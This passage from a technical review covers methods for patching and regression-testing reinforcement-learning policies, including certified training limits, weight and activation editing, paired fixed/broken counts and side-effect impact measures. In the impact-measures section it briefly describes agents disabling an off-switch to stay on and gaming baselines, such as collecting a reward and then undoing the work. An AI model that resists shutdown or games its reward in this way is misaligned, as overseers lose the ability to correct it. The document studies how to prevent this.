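Suppose the designer wants to protect the two-weight network's decision to go right with the key ($c = 1$). This requires $w + b > 0$, and the base policy has $w = 0$ and $b = 3$. The largest box extends up to 1.5 either way for each weight, so $w$ lies between −1.5 and 1.5 and $b$ between 1.5 and 4.5. Every network inside the box goes right with the key.

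But without the key, the output is $b - w$, which is above 0 everywhere inside the box, so no permitted network favours going left. The guarantee therefore rules out the patch. A network with $w = 3$ and $b = 0$ meets both requirements, but it is outside the box.

The result depends on the base network. A network with $w = 1$ and $b = 2$ also goes right in both situations, but it already responds to the key. Its box lets $w$ rise almost to 2.5 and $b$ fall almost to 0.5, which allows it to go left without the key 88% of the time. Anisimov and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem guarantees safety but doesn't guarantee that the safe region contains a policy that succeeds at either the old or the new task.

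#### Tests of SafeAdapt and CertAlign

The first test was Frozen Lake, a grid in which an agent must reach a goal without falling through holes in the ice. The agent learned one map and then trained on a second with the holes in different places. The table shows averages over ten runs for a 4×4 grid.

| Method | Old map: runs without a fall | Old map: reached goal | New map: reached goal |
|---|---|---|---|
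| Base policy | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 10% | 0% | 100% |
| EWC | 60% | 30% | 100% |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 90% | 100% |

SafeAdapt preserved safety on the old map without hurting performance on the new one, although on an 8×8 grid it did slightly worse than the other methods on the new map. The input identified the agent's current map, which makes the two tasks easier to separate.

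In the second test, the agent collects good apples and avoids poisoned ones. This test had no such signal. SafeAdapt again chose a safe action in every dangerous state, but its reward on the old layout dropped from 1.96 to 0.91, the same as after plain fine-tuning. The proof covers only the listed safe actions, not success at the old task.

The same researchers, Anisimov, Wicker and Belardinelli, address this gap in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual RL via Certified Alignment* (ICML 2026). Their method, CertAlign, restricts training to a set of weights for which the policy provably keeps the old task's behaviour, not only its safety. Like their earlier method, it uses a smooth condition that implies the requirement and returns updates to the permitted set. In tests on Frozen Lake and on Lunar Lander, where the agent lands a spacecraft, CertAlign was the only method that preserved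 the old behaviour both provably and in the tests, and it could still learn some of the new task.

For a patch, the behaviour to protect would be the base policy's action in every state outside the scope. SafeAdapt can list such states because its environments are finite. In an environment with continuous measurements, a proof for a finite list of states doesn't automatically cover the states between them. The limits on the weights also become tighter than necessary in larger networks, because passing ranges through many layers overestimates how much the output can vary.

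### Editing the weights directly

A network can be corrected without retraining if it is already capable of the right behaviour. Abbas and Seraj showed this in *Distilling Instructions into Weights* (November 2026) with a robot policy of 3.35 billion weights. When told to "put the cube then the banana in the bowl", the simulated robot picked up the cube but usually dropped it before reaching the bowl.

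They replayed 21 of these decisions with the same images and changed only the instruction. Calling the cube by another name corrected none of the 21 mistakes, but putting the words "in the bowl" directly after the mention of the cube corrected all but one to three. The robot had apparently understood the original instruction to mean that only the banana belonged in the bowl. It succeeded in 22 of 32 runs with the clearer instruction, compared with 3 of 32 with the original, so it already had the necessary skill.

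The edit makes the network process the original instruction as it would process the clearer one. For one weight matrix in each of 17 layers, Abbas and Seraj recorded the inputs under the original instruction, averaged over six of the mistakes. These inputs form the rows of a matrix $K$. The rows of $V$ contain the difference between the layer's output under the clearer instruction and under the original. The change to the weights is

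$$\Delta W = K^\top (K K^\top + \lambda I)^{-1} V,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ is a small number that keeps the result stable. This is close to the smallest change that produces the desired outputs, and it takes a single calculation.

#### Where the edit applies

A simplified case with one recorded input $k$ and one desired change $v$ shows what this does to other situations. The edit changes the output for any input $x$ by

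$$\frac{x \cdot k}{k \cdot k + \lambda}\, v.$$

The edit does not change the network's output for inputs orthogonal to $k$, and it changes the output for inputs similar to $k$ in proportion to their similarity. Its scope is therefore gradual and depends on how the network represents situations. In the two-weight corridor network, with $\lambda$ close to zero, the edit gives the same percentages as the training table above, including the regression when the key signal is weak. Adding the state with the key as a second row of $K$, with a desired change of zero, prevents the regression.

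#### Results

Abbas and Seraj compared the edited and unedited policies from the same simulated starting points. They had not used these starting points to build the edit, except for results labelled "practice" in the table.

| Task and edit | Before | After | Runs fixed | Runs broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube then banana, full edit | 27 of 128 | 106 of 128 | 81 | 2 |
| Cube then banana, small edit | 19 of 128 | 102 of 128 | 86 | 3 |
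| Pick up eyeglasses, full edit | 22 of 64 | 44 of 64 | 31 | 9 |
| Cube left of the bowl, full edit | 8 of 64 | 36 of 64 | 33 | 5 |
| Cube right of the bowl, full edit (practice) | 0 of 32 | 0 of 32 | 0 | 0 |

The unedited policy scored 27 in one comparison and 19 in another because the same policy gives different results when rerun from the same starts. The gains on the main task are far larger than this variation. A random change of the same size did not help; the policy succeeded in 9 of 64 runs, compared with 13 before.

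The edit was meant to correct one misread instruction, so its effects on the eyeglasses and on placing the cube to the left were unplanned. Nobody predicted that it would help on the left but not on the right. Abbas and Seraj found no significant harm on the other tasks, but they tested most of them with only 32 pairs of runs. That sample can reliably detect only changes of about 27 percentage points or more, so they could have missed a moderate regression.

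The small version of the edit takes up only 0.16% as many numbers as the policy has weights, but applying it changes 7.4% of the stored values. In a direct comparison, it succeeded in 41 of 64 runs, and the full edit succeeded in 55.

The edit worked best in the part of the network that reads the instruction, where the misunderstanding arose. Applying the same method to the part that generates movements let the robot succeed in 20 of 64 runs, compared with 5 without an edit. A simple edit to the final output layer gave no successes, because the gripper closed immediately in 94% of runs.

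#### Failures that an edit could not fix

The method depends on finding an input that already works. One task required the robot to pick up a flat box that was too wide for its gripper at the usual angle. Ten edits changed the movement, but none led to a success. In a stacking task, an edit reduced the number of decisions to close the gripper on empty air from 73 to 5. Successful runs rose only from 35 to 39 out of 64, and the robot still could not place the third cube accurately.

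Abbas and Seraj conclude that designers should edit a network if it behaves correctly on some input, and train it if it does not. The corridor's base network goes right with and without the key, so there is no correct behaviour to copy. A designer could still write the desired output into $V$ by hand, but in a large network nobody knows which internal values represent "go left for the key".

### Editing activations while the policy runs

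Another way to patch a policy is to leave its weights unchanged and edit the network's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes for each decision. Das, Chiu and colleagues (June 2026) did this in *Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing* with a team of eight simulated quadrotors, which are small four-rotor drones. The base policy flies the drones to their goals and avoids obstacles, and the researchers wanted them to fly in square formations of four on the way.

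Their method takes 30 activations from the middle of the network and converts them into a longer list of features, most of which are zero at any time. A separate network, called a sparse autoencoder, learns this conversion and its reverse. The researchers select the features that correlate most with good formation flying. A small steering policy then learns by reinforcement learning to change each selected feature $\ell_j$ to

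$$\ell'_j = m_j\,\ell_j + c_j,$$

with new values of $m_j$ and $c_j$ at every step. The system converts the features back into activations, and the frozen rest of the network turns these into rotor commands.

| Method | Formation error | Runs without collision | Drones that reached their goal safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 0.280 | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| Fine-tuning the weights | 0.199 | 93.5% | 89.0% |
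| Learned correction to the final action | 0.247 | 94.6% | 94.4% |
| Activation editing | 0.086 | 98.5% | 99.4% |

Activation editing learned the new behaviour better than fine-tuning and kept more of the old. The fine-tuning used no rehearsal or penalty to protect the old behaviour, so the comparison doesn't show how well it would have done with such protection. The details of the edit also mattered. Adding $c_j$ without multiplying by $m_j$ gave nearly the same formation error, 0.096, but only 76.4% of runs had no collision. Editing all 30 activations directly, without selecting features, raised the error to 0.797.

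The method can also produce behaviour that the base policy was never trained for. When the researchers added surveillance cameras to the room, drones using the edited policy reduced their exposure to the cameras by about two thirds, while the share of collision-free runs fell from 99.1% to 96.5%. The researchers also ran the formation policy on four real drones without further training, with all computation on board.

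The steering policy acts at every step, so it changes the whole behaviour and is not yet a patch. A designer could limit it to a scope by switching it off elsewhere, where the network would then compute exactly what it did before. None of the weight-changing methods without a proof has this property. However, the steering policy has to stay in place permanently, like a shield. Das and colleagues give no formal guarantee of safety or stability while it is active, and a formation edit that is harmless at each step could still lead the drones into a part of the room where the base policy does badly.

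### Can a subgoal be changed inside the network?

All these methods describe the desired behaviour through rewards, examples or a working instruction. If a network stored its current goal in an identifiable place, a designer could change the goal there without changing the agent's skills. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked for such a place in one of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents, which had learned to go to the top-right corner as well as to the cheese.

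They found that 11 of the 128 grids of activations about halfway through the network seemed to track the position of the cheese. To test this, they replaced the values in these 11 grids with values from another maze. If the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, the agent's most likely move at a critical junction changed in 40% of cases. If it was in the same place, the move changed in only 11%. The grids therefore mainly carry the position of the cheese, but also some other information.

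They then redirected the agent by setting one of 32,768 activations to a high value at the chosen location. The agent often went there and ignored the real cheese. They measured this by the average probability, per step, that the agent follows the direct path to the target. Across all the squares of 13×13 mazes this was 0.647, and it rose to 0.695 when they edited all 11 grids. At 0.695 per step, an agent would follow a ten-step path without a detour only about 3% of the time, though it might still arrive by another route.

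The edit worked best for targets near the path to the top-right corner, where the agent tended to go anyway. Moving the real cheese worked better than any edit, which suggests that other parts of the network also track it. The edits could change where the agent looked for cheese only because the agent already represented cheese and tended to go to it.

#### Transplanting weights in Craftax

Craftax is a game similar to Minecraft, in which an agent gathers resources, makes tools and fights monsters. A preliminary experiment with a Craftax agent of about 5 million weights began with a search for the agent's current goal in its activations. Simple classifiers could predict likely goals from the activations, but they did equally well from the raw game state. Pushing the activations in the directions these classifiers had learned did not make the agent pursue other goals.

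In the second attempt, the researcher fine-tuned copies of the agent on new rewards, such as one given only for killing cows, and transplanted a small fraction of their weights into the original. Transplanting 500 to 50,000 weights, or 0.01% to 1% of the network, was enough for the original agent to match the fine-tuned one on the new reward.

This comes closer to a patch that can be stored and applied separately, but it has three limitations. The designer still has to fine-tune the agent first, so the transplant saves storage but not training. The score counted only the new reward, so it doesn't show whether the agent still played the rest of the game well. Most of the new goals already helped the agent in ordinary play. The researcher found a separate set of weights for each goal, not a common place where any goal could be inserted, and interpreted the result as strengthening existing reflexes,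 which an agent that had never learned to fetch a key would lack.

### Choosing a method

The methods differ mainly in what the designer must already have and in what they can promise about states outside the scope.

| Method | What it needs | Guarantee outside the scope | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retraining | A reward and practice in the scope | None | Can change any other behaviour |
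| Retraining with rehearsal | Also states from outside the scope | None, but it trains directly against regressions there | Protects poorly what the examples leave out |
| Retraining with a penalty or distance limit | Also the old policy or its weights | None for any particular state | May resist the patch itself |
| Retraining with certified limits | A list of protected states and their permitted actions | A proof for the listed states | The permitted weights may exclude the patch |
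| Weight edit | An input for which the network already behaves correctly | None | Cannot add a missing skill |
| Activation edit | Access to the running network, a reward and training for the steering policy | Exact old computation if switched off there | Must stay in place |

The simplest exact solution is to leave the old network unchanged, train a second one for the scope, and use a test to choose between them at run time. This directly implements the definition of a policy patch. In the corridor, the test is easy because the state records the cell and the key. A robot that receives camera images has no ready-made feature for "holding the cube above the table", so the test would have to be a learned classifier. When the classifier is wrong, the wrong network runs, so a designer who wants a guarantee has to check the classifier instead of the policy.

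## Measuring whether a patch worked and what else it changed

After merging a patch, the designer has to check four things to find out what it did, and each needs its own measure. The table applies these measures to the corridor patch with the scope "cell 1 or 2, key not held". It assumes that cell 1 contains a vase, which breaks when the agent walks into it.

| Question | Measure | Result for the corridor patch |
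|---|---|---|
| Does the agent now reach the subgoal? | Success rate in the situation the designer corrected | It takes the key from cell 2 |
| Does the fix carry over to similar cases? | Success rate in similar situations not used in training | It works from cell 1 but not from cell 3 |
| What got worse elsewhere? | Number of cases that the base policy handled and the patched policy fails | With the key in cell 3, the base policy took it on the way out, but the patched agent never leaves |
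| What damage does no reward term record? | Difference in the environment after runs of both policies | The vase breaks |

A designer who tested only the original situation would see a complete success. Testing only states outside the patch's scope would also miss the regression with the key in cell 3. That regression happens in states that fit the patch's description, because the description doesn't mention where the key is.

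### The Mario user study

Arzate Cruz and Igarashi tested their system with 13 students and staff members aged 20 to 34, none of them experts in reinforcement learning. Eight had a background in computer science, three in design and two in the humanities, and all had played *Super Mario Bros.* before. The researchers explained the system with an example, then asked each participant to fix the three bugs that stopped the bot from finishing the test level and encouraged them to change its style of play in at least one way.

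| Result | Value |
|---|---|
| Participants whose bot could finish the level | 12 of 13 (92.3%) |
| Participants who made every change they wanted | 8 of 13 (61.5%) |
| Participants who preferred to ask only "why didn't" questions | 9 of 13 (69.2%) |
| Mean time spent fixing the three bugs | 24.67 minutes |
| Total time spent using the system | 30 to 190 minutes |

The one unsuccessful participant could not stop the bot from jumping in circles. Others went beyond the task. Some taught the bot to kill enemies when a low platform limited its jump, and one made it attack enemies behind it.

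With only 13 participants, these percentages are imprecise. The 95% confidence intervals are 64% to almost 100% for the share who can get the bot through the level, and 32% to 86% for the share who can make every change they want.

Finishing the level is good evidence that the bot handles the corrected situations. It also gives a limited test for regressions, because a patch that ruined another part of the same level would have stopped the bot there. But the study left several things unmeasured:

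- The participants developed their patches on the same level that counted as the test, so the study doesn't show whether the fixes carry over to other levels.
- There was no systematic test for regressions. An obvious check would have been to run each patched bot on the level where the base policy had trained.
- The result for finishing the level comes from a yes-or-no survey question. It doesn't show how reliably the bot finishes, or whether it now collects fewer coins or takes longer.
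- No group used the patching tool without the explanations, so it is unclear how much the explanations contributed.

### Counting fixed and broken cases

Comparing average scores before and after a patch, the usual way to look for regressions, shows only the number of cases fixed minus the number broken. If a patched policy solves 10 more cases out of 100, the patch may have fixed 10 and broken none, or fixed 40 and broken 30.

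To tell which cases a patch fixed and which it broke, the designer has to run the base and patched policies on the same cases, giving both policies the same start state and random seed in each case. The seed is the number that determines a simulator's random events. A case is fixed if only the patched policy solves it, and broken if only the base policy does.

Researchers studying classifier updates have counted cases this way for years. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) calls a broken case a negative flip and divides the number of flips by the total number of cases. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026), which applies the idea to language models, divides by the number of cases that the old model got right. If the base policy solves 40 of 100 cases and a patch breaks 10 of those 40, the first rate is 10% and the second is 25%. The second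 is more informative for a weak base policy because it gives the share of working behaviour that the patch broke.

#### A worked paired test

Suppose a designer tests a patch on 100 cases and the number solved falls from 90 to 82. The drop might be due to the particular cases the designer happened to choose. The standard check for this is McNemar's test, which ignores the cases where both policies do equally well. If the patch made no difference on balance, each remaining case would be equally likely to be fixed or broken, like a coin toss. With $b$ broken and $c$ fixed cases, the probability of a split at least this uneven is

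$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{\min(b,c)} \binom{b+c}{k}\,\frac{1}{2^{\,b+c}}.$$

With 9 broken and 1 fixed, this gives $p = 2 \times (1 + 10)/1024 \approx 0.02$, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

| Broken | Fixed | Cases solved | $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 90 → 82 | 0.02 |
| 18 | 10 | 90 → 82 | 0.18 |

If the designer had tested each policy on a separate set of 100 cases, the same totals would give a $p$-value of about 0.10, and the designer would not know which cases had changed.

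The second patch in the table broke twice as many cases as the first, but the test gives weaker evidence against it because it measures only whether a patch breaks more cases than it fixes. In a simulator that always gives the same result for the same seed, all 18 broken cases are real regressions, whatever the $p$ value. The designer should look at the broken cases individually and use the test only to judge the overall balance of fixed and broken cases.

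The test also needs enough changed cases. Five broken and none fixed gives $p = 0.06$, so reaching the usual threshold of 0.05 takes at least six changed cases. *Don't Regenerate, Debug* (2026), a study of an agent that repairs code for AI accelerators, applies the test to 27 programs. It treats differences that aren't statistically significant only as hints about the direction of the effect.

#### Agents that vary from run to run

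Some agents, such as the edited robot policy of Abbas and Seraj (81 runs fixed, 2 broken), behave differently each time even with the same seed, so a case that breaks after a patch may have broken by chance. The simplest control is to run the unpatched policy twice and count how many cases change between runs. If about five break without any patch, seven broken cases after a patch are little cause for concern.

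More runs per case also help. *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) tested an agent that edits itself. With eight seeds per task, almost all the variation in the differences between tasks was noise, so the researchers ran a new test with 48 fresh seeds per task. The edited agent completed 45.2% of its episodes and the unedited agent 41.6%, a difference of 3.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 5.2).

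A test may show no regression only because it was too small. *AgentAssay* (2026) therefore allows three verdicts. A new version fails if its success rate shows a statistically significant drop of at least a chosen size. It passes only if there is no significant drop and the test was large enough to detect a drop of that size. Otherwise the result is inconclusive. If the two versions run on separate cases, a test with an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 90% to 80% takes about 155 runs per version. Detecting a drop to 85% takes about 540.

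### Corrections that fix and break at the same time

Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *Trace2Skill* how much damage a net gain can hide. They improve a skill, the written instructions a language model follows when it edits spreadsheets. Their patches change this text rather than a policy, but gains and losses can be counted the same way. In one experiment, they added the most promising patch in each of ten rounds and recorded which tasks' results changed.

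| | Fixed | Broken | Net change | $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 57 | 21 | +36 | 0.00006 |
| Another step | 26 | 46 | −20 | 0.02 |

By the paired test, which is not part of Ni and colleagues' analysis, the first step clearly improved the agent and the second probably made it worse. The first step still broke 21 tasks. None of the selected patches came from a test task, so they were not aimed at the tasks they broke. Ni and colleagues examined the changes individually and found that most fixes were related to the patch's content, while most breakages were not. Overall accuracy rose for a few rounds and then levelled off.

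The selection method probably contributed to this. It tested candidate patches on only 32 tasks, so a single task changed the score by about three percentage points, and a patch could be selected by chance. Merging all the patches at once worked better than adding them one by one. A search over combinations of patches did better still on most measures, but it required building and testing a new set of instructions for every combination.

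Some of the flips are probably noise, because this agent's pass rate on 200 tasks had a standard deviation of 8 points across three seeds with the same instructions. Even so, the net changes in both steps are larger than would normally occur if flips were equally likely in either direction.

The same study shows why a correction needs testing on the agent that will use it. Human-written spreadsheet instructions raised a larger model's pass rate from 28% to 48% but lowered a smaller model's from 19% to 10%.

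### Rare failures

A regression that happens rarely may not appear in any test of ordinary size. The pole-balancing policy that König and colleagues examined fails from 12 of 100 million sampled start states. The probability that 1,000 test episodes include such a failure is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{12}{10^8}\right)^{1000} \approx 0.00012,$$

or about 0.012%. For a 95% chance of seeing one, a tester would need about 25 million episodes. In general, if $n$ episodes contain no failure, the tester can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about $3/n$. After 1,000 clean episodes, it could still be 0.3%.

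The designer of a patch usually knows which situation to test. Suppose that situation comes up in one episode out of 200, and the patched agent still fails there 20% of the time. Ordinary testing would produce about one failure in 1,000 episodes, while 1,000 episodes that start in the situation would produce about 200. Multiplying the 20% by the situation's frequency then gives the overall failure rate of 0.1%.

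This doesn't help with failures that nobody suspects. For those, the designer needs a search that steers towards dangerous situations, like the fuzzing methods used to find faults, or a proof that covers every start state.

### When resembling a good policy is misleading

A designer could measure how similar the patched policy is to one they trust, instead of measuring results. It seems reasonable to expect a policy that acts more like a good one to perform more like it too. Zhu and Chang tested this in their hotel-pricing experiment, where the editors saw no revenue figures and knew the rule-based reference policy only through reports on price differences in 12 regions.

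The researchers compared price distributions by adding up the absolute differences between the shares of each price:

$$D(p,q) = \sum_a |p(a) - q(a)|.$$

The result is 0 if the two policies have identical price frequencies and 2 if they have no price in common. The researchers calculated it once for all bookings together and once for each simulated episode, averaging the episode results. They also checked which prices the edited policy would choose in the situations the reference policy encountered.

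| Policy | Revenue per available room | Distance, all episodes together | Distance within episodes | Distance in the reference's situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 108.75 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Language model | 108.47 | 0.266 | 0.609 | 1.197 |
| Direct conversion of the reports into prices | 107.90 | 0.485 | 0.685 | 1.108 |
| Unedited policy with one fixed price | 102.75 | 1.153 | 1.153 | 1.153 |
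| Guided search, 2,461 candidates | 99.70 | 0.074 | 0.746 | 0.422 |
| Tree search, 500 candidates | 98.91 | 0.214 | 0.766 | 0.328 |
| Random search, 2,461 candidates | 93.90 | 0.090 | 0.883 | 0.680 |

The three search programs came closest to the reference's overall mix of prices and to the prices it chose in the situations it had encountered, but all three earned less than the policy they started from. The language model earned almost as much as the reference, although its prices in those situations were further from the reference's than the unedited policy's were. Two of the search programs tested about as many candidates as the language model, so a smaller number of candidates doesn't explain their poor results.

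For example, suppose the reference charges 100 on quiet nights and 200 on busy ones, and an edited policy does the opposite. If there are equally many nights of each kind, the overall mix of prices is identical, so the distance is 0, but the hotel is empty on quiet nights and charges too little on busy ones. Measuring the distance within each episode catches more of these errors, and it ranked the five edited policies in the same order as their revenue. But the unedited policy had the largest distance, although three edited policies earned less.

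The corridor has the same problem. The patch for "cell 2, key not held" agrees with the base policy in six of the seven states, and the patch that also covers cell 1 agrees in only five. Yet with the first patch the agent moves between two cells forever, and with the second it takes the key and leaves. Low agreement with the base policy outside the patch's scope is still a useful warning sign, especially for neural networks, but checking agreement can't replace running the patched policy and measuring the results.

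The hotel study also used the same seeds for both policies, which made the comparison much more precise. The revenue figures for the language model and the reference each have a margin of error of about 0.9. If the two had run on separate episodes, the margin for the difference would be about 1.3. Because they ran on the same 5,000 episodes, it was only 0.4. The difference was −0.28, with a confidence interval of −0.69 to 0.15. Separate episodes would have required about nine times as many runs for the same precision.

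### Damage that no reward term records

Paired counts can reveal environmental side effects if the designer knows what to compare, such as whether a vase is intact at the end of each run. Impact measures are meant to detect such damage without a list of things to check, by measuring how much an action reduces, or changes, what the agent can do afterwards.

#### Relative reachability

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the agent's reward at each step:

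$$r(s_t,a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1}).$$

Here $s'_{t+1}$ is a baseline state to which the method compares the actual state, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The deviation $d$ is the average loss of reachability over all states:

$$d(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal S|}\sum_{s\in\mathcal S}\max\big(R(s'_t;s) - R(s_t;s),\,0\big).$$

$R(x;y)$ measures how easily the agent can get from state $x$ to state $y$. In the simplest version, it is the highest probability of ever reaching $y$ under any policy. Breaking a vase makes every state in which it is intact unreachable, and breaking a hundred vases makes even more states unreachable. An older measure depends only on whether the agent can return to the baseline state, so it gives the same maximum penalty in both cases.

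The choice of baseline matters as much as the formula:

| Baseline | Unwanted behaviour it can cause |
|---|---|
| The state at the start of the episode | The agent prevents changes made by others. In one test, it took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt before a customer could eat it. |
| The state if the agent had never acted | The agent undoes its own good work. It saved a vase from falling off a belt, collected the reward and put the vase back. |
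| The state if the agent had skipped only its latest action | Neither of these, but it misses delayed damage unless the method also simulates what happens next. |

In small grid worlds, the third baseline with relative reachability avoided all the unwanted behaviours that Krakovna and colleagues tested for.

#### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure the agent's ability to earn other rewards instead of its ability to reach states. They choose a set of extra reward functions $R_1, \dots, R_n$, learn a Q function for each, and train the agent on

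$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)},$$

where $\varnothing$ means doing nothing. An action is costly if it greatly changes how well the agent could pursue these other goals. The penalty covers gains as well as losses. Otherwise an agent that expects someone to switch it off could disable the switch without a penalty, because staying on improves its prospects for every other goal.

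The extra rewards can be random. In one test, five random reward functions were enough to keep the agent from pushing a crate into a corner from which it could not be recovered. When the method compared only single steps, it did not stop the agent from disabling its off-switch, because the effect came later. The strength $\lambda$ also needs care, since the agent never went to its goal when $\lambda$ was above 1. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends the method by adjusting $\lambda$ while the agent runs, which gives a guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes.

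#### Impact penalties in a goal-only patch

An impact penalty looks like a natural complement to a goal-only reward, which removes any penalties in the original reward. In the corridor, suppose the state also records whether the vase is intact. There are nine possible situations before the exit:

- the vase is intact and the agent is in cell 2 or 3 without the key (two situations);
- the vase is broken and the agent is in cell 1, 2 or 3 without the key (three);
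- the vase is broken and the agent has the key, in any cell from 0 to 3 (four).

The baseline is the agent standing still. When the agent steps from cell 2 into cell 1, it breaks the vase and loses access to the two situations where the vase is intact, so the deviation is 2/9, or 0.22. No one has to specify that vases matter to get this result. But when the agent then takes the key, it can no longer return to the three situations without the key. The deviation is 3/9, or 0.33, so by this measure reaching the subgoal is a bigger side effect than breaking the vase.

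With a reward of 1 for the key, fetching it is worth $0.9 - 0.52\beta$ and standing still is worth 0, so the agent breaks the vase and takes the key whenever $\beta$ is below 1.72. Without a vase in the corridor, it would fetch the key for any $\beta$ below 2.33. The agent fetches the key when nothing is in the way but leaves it when the vase would break only if $\beta$ is between these two values. Krakovna and colleagues accept that some tasks require irreversible changes, such as breaking eggs for an omelette, and rely on $\beta$ to balance these against the reward. A patch can require them too, as with the Mario bot's subgoal of killing an enemy, and the designer would have to find the right $\beta$ again for each subgoal.

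There are further difficulties:

- Standing still is a poor baseline in a dangerous situation. If the Mario bot would die by doing nothing, almost any other action looks harmless in comparison. Krakovna and colleagues give the similar example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing leads to a crash, so the agent pays no penalty for spilling coffee in the car.
- The agent's state has to include whatever might be damaged. If the corridor's state doesn't record the vase, breaking it changes nothing that the measure can detect.
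- A patch's training ends at the subgoal, so the penalty leaves out what the agent does afterwards.
- Learning the extra Q functions takes much more experience than a patch provides. Turner and colleagues used 6,000 episodes in small grid worlds, while the Mario system stops after three successes.

One advantage of the restricted environment is that it is small, so reachability between all pairs of states is easy to compute if the system has a model of the environment. This is impractical in large environments. The Mario system learns such a model, but it covers only the transitions that the bot tried.

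Impact measures therefore seem more useful for testing patches than for training them. The designer can compute the deviation at every step of the patched agent's runs and inspect the largest values. In the corridor, this would flag two steps, which the designer would recognise as reaching the subgoal and breaking a vase. The designer would not need to choose a $\beta$.

### A test protocol

These methods can be combined into a routine for each new patch:

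1. **Fix the tests before training.** The designer writes down what counts as reaching the subgoal, how large a loss elsewhere is acceptable, and how many seeds to use. Otherwise it's tempting to choose the measure that makes the patch look good.

2. **Set aside held-out states.** Some of the situations that fit the patch's description should play no part in its training. They should vary in everything the description leaves out, such as the position of the key. A further set should stay unused until the designer has chosen the final version. Zhu and Chang did this with the 5,000 episodes in their final test.

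3. **Choose protected cases.** These are cases that the base policy handles and the patch must not break. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) suggests compiling critical use cases, as software testers do. For a patch, the list should also include states that differ from the scope in one feature, and the states the agent enters when it leaves the scope. Each case should be a complete run. The protected states in Malomgré and Simoens' reward patches guard only the reward, and a check for safety alone would have missed the cycling in Cascioli and colleagues' block-stacking task.

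4. **Add matched controls.** Running the base policy twice shows how many cases change by chance. If the patch involved further training, a copy of the policy that trained equally long from ordinary starts shows what the extra training achieved by itself, as in the control group of König and colleagues. A deliberately misdirected correction, like Zhu and Chang's shuffled reports, shows whether the diagnosis mattered.

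5. **Run every version on the same seeds.** The designer counts fixed and broken cases, examines each broken one, and compares the state of the environment at the end of the runs.

6. **Accept, reject or test further.** *AgentDevel* (2026), which treats changes to an agent like software releases, uses the counts of fixed and broken cases to decide whether a new version replaces the old one.

Cao and colleagues apply a similar acceptance rule to their household agents. They accept a change to an agent's rules only if the score on the protected cases doesn't fall and the change either improves the target cases or leaves them equal while improving a measure such as the number of invalid actions. Starting from an agent that could do nothing, three rounds of changes solved 41, 18 and 75 games without any measured regression. These add up to 134, the size of the benchmark's test set, so the result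 doesn't clearly show that the changes carry over to new games. The first round also had no protected cases yet. Because the rule compares total scores, it would accept a change that breaks one protected case and fixes another. Requiring that no protected case breaks would prevent this, at least for agents that behave the same way in every run.

After adding each patch, the designer has to repeat the tests on the policy that contains all the patches so far. The tests also check that the new patch preserves earlier corrections, so the vase patch that conflicts with the key patch would fail immediately.

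Testing every patch creates two problems. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one across 20 patches is 64%, so the designer should rerun a suspected regression on fresh seeds before rejecting a patch. Small losses can also add up. If each patch may lower the success rate on the protected cases by up to two percentage points from the previous version, ten patches could lower it by 20 points without failing any test. The designer should therefore compare each new version with the original base policy as well as the previous version.
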